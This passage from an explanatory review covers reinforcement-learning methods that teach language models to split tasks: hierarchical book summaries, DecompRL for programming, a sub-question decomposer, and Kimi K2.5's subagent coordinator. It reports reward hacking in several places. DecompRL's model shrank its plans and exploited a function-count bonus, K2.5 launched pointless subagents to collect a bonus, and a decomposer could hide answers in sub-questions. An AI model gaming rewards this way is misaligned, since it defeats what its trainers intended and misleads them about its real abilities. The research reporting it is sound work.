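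For the main test, contractors read 40 popular books published in 2020, too recent to be in GPT-3's training data, and rated summaries of them from 1 to 7. The best model's summaries got a 6 just over 5% of the time and a 5 just over 15% of the time. OpenAI describes a 6 as similar to the average human-written summary. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than those people wrote. At the largest model size, reinforcement learning clearly worked better than imitating the contractors' examples.

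Summaries of whole books received lower ratings than the summaries from any single step, because errors accumulated as summaries were combined. More training on the upper levels did not help. Models trained only on a book's opening passages and the first summary that combines them did about as well as models trained at every level.

Some errors came from the fixed division. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but the model had only the passage and described a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues suggest that learning where to divide a book might prevent some of these errors. Learned division might not help with a theme that builds up through details too small for any chapter summary to include.

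### DecompRL

A model can also choose the parts itself. In *DecompRL*, Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this for competitive programming problems. One copy of the model writes a plan, which lists up to six functions and describes what each should do. A second copy writes several versions of each function without seeing the code for the others, so the plan has to describe the functions well enough for them to work together. A program then combines one version of each function into a complete solution, and repeats this for different combinations. With three functions and eight versions of each, 25 calls to the model (one for the plan and 24 for the functions) produce $8^3=512$ programs.

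The reward depends only on complete programs, each of which earns 1 if it passes all the hidden tests and 0 otherwise. If a share $p$ of the programs pass, their combined score is

$$u(p)=\beta\log\big(1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}\big).$$

This score rises steeply at first, so the first few successes count the most. With $\beta=0.3$, the score is 0.61 when a quarter of the programs pass and 0.80 when half do. The credit for each part is the score with that part minus the score without it.

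Suppose there are two functions, A and B, with two versions of each, and only the program that combines A1 with B1 passes. The score is 0.61. Removing A1 would leave no passing programs and lower the score to 0, so A1 gets a credit of +0.61. Removing A2 would leave two programs, one of which passes, and raise the score to 0.80, so A2 gets −0.19. DecompRL applies the same calculation to eight competing plans for each problem, so a plan gets credit for leading to working programs, regardless of how many functions it has.

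The table shows the share of 279 recent problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved. The model wrote the same number of tokens per problem under each method. The pass@8 column shows results for RLVR that rewards the model if at least one of eight tries succeeds.

| Tokens per problem | Before training | GRPO | RLVR for pass@8 | DecompRL |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% | 15% | 18% |
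| 5,000 | 16% | 29% | 27% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 21% | 32% | 31% | 25% |
| 50,000 | 30% | 38% | 39% | 40% |
| 100,000 | 33% | 40% | 41% | 44% |
| 500,000 | 39% | 44% | 46% | 48% |

DecompRL is well behind at 5,000 tokens and slightly ahead from 50,000 onward. At 500,000 tokens, it leads the best alternative by two points, or about six problems. On easy problems, it does worse than the model it started from. Decugis and colleagues recommend using it to find solutions to hard problems, which could then serve as training examples, not as a replacement for ordinary reinforcement learning.

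For the same number of tokens, DecompRL also uses more computing time, because it tests many more programs. To produce and test 512 programs, it wrote about 4,000 tokens instead of 198,000, but running the tests took about 11,900 seconds either way, so total computing time fell only from 14,000 to 11,900 seconds. Elapsed time fell more, by up to a factor of 3.6, when few graphics processors were available to run the model.

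There is some evidence that the model learned to plan better. Before training, asking it for separate functions lowered its single-try accuracy by three points, but training more than made up for this drop. In one comparison, training only the copy that writes the plans worked about as well as training both copies.

But the plans contained fewer functions as training went on. Decugis and colleagues call this "size collapse" and consider it a form of reward hacking, since a plan with one function is just ordinary programming. The collapse also seems to have been harmful, because models that wrote larger plans gained more from extra attempts. When the researchers tried a bonus based on the number of functions, the model exploited it. Training the two copies in turn delayed the collapse.

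### A model that writes sub-questions

In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model, the decomposer, to split mathematics problems into simpler sub-questions that help another model solve them. The second model attempted each problem several times with the list of sub-questions in its prompt. The decomposer earned a reward of 1 if its list had the right format and at least one attempt reached the known answer, and 0 otherwise. No person or stronger model wrote or graded the sub-questions.

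Suppose the solver gets four attempts, each with a 20% chance of success. With a useless list of sub-questions, the decomposer still gets the reward 59% of the time ($1-0.8^4$). A list that doubles the solver's chance to 40% per attempt raises this to 87%, so over many samples GRPO favours the more helpful lists. However, the reward depends only on the format and whether the solver succeeds, so the decomposer can also get full reward by working out the answer itself and hiding it in a sub-question, without dividing the task.

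Chen and colleagues then used the trained decomposer to help train a separate model, the reasoner. When the reasoner did badly on a training problem, it tried again with the decomposer's sub-questions. It then learned to reproduce its successful solutions from the problem alone, because it would have no sub-questions when tested. Some of these solutions did not carefully handle cases that the sub-questions had not mentioned, so the researchers trained the reasoner on them under a different prompt to limit the harm.

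Chen and colleagues report that the reasoner scored higher on a set of eight mathematics tests than models trained by competing methods. Models also solved more problems in repeated tries when the prompt included sub-questions. The researchers conclude that the models already had the knowledge they needed but could not put it together without help. Specific sub-questions improved accuracy more when the model had one try, but more abstract ones helped more over many tries, probably because they left the solver more freedom.

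The reasoner learns from solutions that follow a good division of the problem, but it gets no reward for dividing a problem itself. Better scores could mean that it has learned to plan, or only that it has trained on more correct solutions to hard problems.

### Kimi K2.5 and its subagents

The largest public attempt to train a model to divide work comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a coordinating model that can create subagents, which are copies of a model that search the web or use other tools, and give them tasks to do in parallel. The coordinator decides how many to create, when, and for what. Moonshot trained only the coordinator and kept the subagents fixed. The final answer can be right even if some subagents failed, or wrong even if some succeeded, so training everything together would have made it hard to tell which part deserved the credit.

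The reward for task $x$ and solution $y$ has three terms:

$$r(x,y)=\lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{perf}}(x,y).$$

The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, measures the quality of the result. Moonshot added $r_{\text{parallel}}$, a bonus for creating subagents, because the coordinator otherwise tended to do all the work itself. Moonshot's Kimi team, which built the model, called this "serial collapse" and described it as a common failure mode. But with the bonus, the coordinator launched many subagents without dividing the task meaningfully, so $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards completed subtasks. Moonshot reduced $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, leaving only $r_{\text{perf}}$ at the end.

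A temporary bonus for using subagents makes sense if a model is bad at dividing work at first. Suppose the coordinator succeeds on 50% of tasks alone and 40% with subagents, but would reach 70% with subagents after practice. If the only reward is 1 for each success, training makes the coordinator use subagents less, so it never gets that practice. A bonus of 0.2 raises the average reward for using subagents to 0.6, above the 0.5 for working alone. Once the success rate with subagents reaches 70%, the bonus is no longer necessary.

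Moonshot also limited the number of steps a task could take, counting the coordinator's steps and those of the slowest subagent in each parallel group. If the coordinator takes one step to launch three subagents that need 10, 12 and 30 steps, the count is 31. If it divides the same 52 steps into 17, 17 and 18, the count is 19. Launching extra subagents doesn't lower the count unless they shorten the longest job. The training tasks also favoured division, since many involved broad searches or long documents and a single agent would have had difficulty finishing them within the limits. The prompts did not tell the coordinator to work in parallel.

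| Test | K2.5 alone | K2.5 with subagents |
|---|---:|---:|
| BrowseComp (hard research questions) | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own test | 41.6% | 58.3% |

On WideSearch, the system with subagents also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. The gains are substantial, but Moonshot designed its own test to reward parallel work, and much of the gain on BrowseComp may come from the extra working memory that subagents provide. A single K2.5 agent that discarded its history whenever its working memory filled up scored 74.9%, only 3.5 points below the version with subagents.

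The comparison measures how much the subagents help, not what the coordinator learned from training. Testing the effect of training would require results for an untrained coordinator with the same subagents, which Moonshot does not report alongside these. Parallel work and accuracy both increased during training, but for part of that time the coordinator received a bonus for parallel work.

There is little outside evidence. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), K2.5 is the only industrial system it covers whose developer has publicly described training the coordinator with reinforcement learning. In *SwarmBench* (2026), which compares several models as coordinators, K2.5 ran the most subagents at once but saved no more time through parallel work than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. So K2.5 seems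 to have learned to use subagents readily, but not to divide work more efficiently than its competitors.

### Dividing the reward

Moonshot kept its subagents fixed partly because a single score for a long task does not show which part went wrong. Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, tried to solve this by dividing the reward. In their example, two attempts at a simulated science experiment both score 0.4. In one, the model fails to collect everything it needs. In the other, it collects the right items but misinterprets the result. GRPO treats the attempts alike, so the model gets no more credit for collecting the right items than for leaving some out.

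The researchers first write a fixed list of subtasks for each kind of task. After each attempt, the model grades itself from 1 to 5 on every subtask and names the step that decided how each one went. If the attempt earned a total reward of $R$ and the grade for subtask $k$ is $g_k$, the subtask's share is

$$r_k=R\,\frac{g_k-1}{\sum_j(g_j-1)}.$$

Suppose the two attempts form a group, and the subtasks are collecting items and interpreting the result. Each subtask's credit is its share minus the group's average share for that subtask, which is 0.2 for both.

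| Attempt | Grades | Shares of the reward | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed some items | Collecting 1, interpreting 5 | 0 and 0.4 | −0.2 and +0.2 |
| Misinterpreted the result | Collecting 5, interpreting 1 | 0.4 and 0 | +0.2 and −0.2 |

The method applies each credit mainly to the text around the step that the model named as decisive. Otherwise, equally important subtasks would cancel out in both attempts. The credits always add up to the reward from the environment, so the model cannot raise its total by grading itself generously.

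A drawback of fixing the total is that equally good work on one part can earn different rewards. For example, a perfect attempt with a reward of 1 and two grades of 5 gets 0.5 for collecting items, while an attempt with a reward of 0.6 and grades of 5 and 1 gets 0.6 for collecting them equally well. Also, if every attempt scores zero, there is no reward to divide.

The method scored 11.5 points higher than ordinary GRPO on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated experiments, and 9.8 points higher on FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling through the ice. On two research and question-answering tasks, the differences were too small to distinguish from noise. Terzolo and colleagues had expected this pattern because the model's performance varied less between subtasks on those two tasks. The full method also lets the model retry failed attempts and learn from the successful retries,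 so dividing the reward may not explain all of the gain. The published margins of error account for the choice of test problems but not for variation between training runs.

People chose the subtasks, as they did for OpenAI's book summaries. The method can make a model better at each subtask, but the model does not learn to find the subtasks.

### Whether splitting arises without a reward for it

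DecompRL and K2.5 gave their models convenient ways to divide a task, but both models still tended to do the work in one piece. This suggests that a reward for the final result does not reliably produce useful division. Rewarding the number of parts did not solve the problem either, since the model in DecompRL exploited the bonus and the one in K2.5 created pointless subagents. Both projects had more success when the reward depended on the result and working in parts gave the model an advantage. That advantage came from many combinations of functions that took little compute in DecompRL, and from tasks too large for a single agent in K2.5.

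Splitting a task into separate functions or subagents has drawbacks that a chain of thought doesn't have. In DecompRL, the model has to write each function without seeing the others, and a subagent has only part of the information. A model could stop splitting tasks this way and still work through a problem in sensible stages within one answer. For small tasks, doing everything in one piece may also be better.

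Still, ordinary RLVR often uses problems that a model can sometimes solve without dividing them, so a new way of dividing them has to compete with a method that already works. This may also be why Llama set fewer explicit subgoals as it learned Countdown.
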